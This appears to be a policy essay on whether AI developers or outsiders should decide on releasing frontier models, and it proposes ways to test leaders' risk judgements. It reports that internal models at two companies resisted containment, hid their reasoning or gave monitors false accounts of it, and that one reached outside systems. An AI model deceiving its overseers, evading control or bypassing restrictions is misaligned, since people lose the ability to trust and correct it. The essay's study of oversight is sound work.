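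Anthropic and OpenAI support some outside checks on developers. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, proposes principles for AI legislation and writes that the danger of losing control of a model depends partly on whether developers are "willing (or required)" to hold it back. Anthropic's policy already says that third parties should ideally judge developers' safety arguments. OpenAI wants mandatory national safety requirements based on what models can do, and supports California bills on independent safety assessments and standards for AI auditors. But a duty to meet requirements or undergo an assessment is weaker than a veto, so a company could support all of these bills and still keep the final decision.

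### Staff who doubt the decision

Employees know nearly as much as the leaders but have less power over the outcome. Mills (2026) spoke to more than two dozen sources for *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, published by Axios on 24 November, and reported that many employees at the two companies no longer believed their strongest internal models could be safely released. The sources said the models had been difficult, if not impossible, to contain or control in internal tests, and that some had shown patterns of hiding their reasoning or writing a false account of it for the people monitoring them.

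Some sources thought the problems could be fixed, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models. Staff were debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. Several employees thought that executives no longer understood how serious the risks were, and people with direct knowledge feared that executives would choose profits over safety.

OpenAI's spokesperson replied that the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe," and that the company's responsibility begins in training and includes how it uses models itself. The spokesperson added that Anthropic might slow down or hold back even when that was costly, and that it had delayed the first stage of training for a recent model to improve security.

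Incidents in both companies' tests have shown that Anthropic is right about internal models, but this also weakens the case for leaving the decision to the company. If a model can harm outsiders before release, the public already bears a risk that one or two executives accepted, possibly weeks before publishing anything about it. Neither reply addressed the employees' main complaint, about the judgement of the people who decide.

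More than two dozen sources are enough to show that serious doubts exist, but the two companies employ thousands of people, and those who talk to a reporter may not be typical. The companies could learn more by anonymously asking everyone who has worked with an unreleased model how likely its release would be to cause a serious incident. If most estimates were far above the figure the executives used, the board would have good reason to ask why.

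### Evidence that could settle part of the dispute

OpenAI could publish how often its leaders have rejected or weakened a recommendation from the Safety Advisory Group, and Anthropic could publish how often its two officers have delayed a model or refused to go ahead with one. Zero refusals would be hard to interpret, but the timing of pauses is more informative. OpenAI's pause in August came after a model had reached outside systems. Pauses made before any incident, because of a forecast or a staff objection, would be better evidence that leaders will accept losses for the public's sake.

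An experiment could test whether company leaders and outsiders judge residual risk differently because they know different things or because they have different interests. A company would give an outside panel the same unredacted file its leaders receive. The panel and the leaders would each record their estimate of the risk, and whether they would accept it, before seeing the other's answers. If the two sides differed at first but agreed once the panel had talked to the engineers, the outsiders had lacked knowledge, and a regulator with too little access would often be wrong. If they agreed about the risk but not about whether to accept it, more information would not help, because they would be disagreeing about whose losses count.

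Both sides could also forecast events common enough to score, such as how many times a model will bypass a restriction during testing in the next three months. A poor record would be a strong reason not to let someone judge the chance of a catastrophe alone, although a good record wouldn't prove that they could judge it well.
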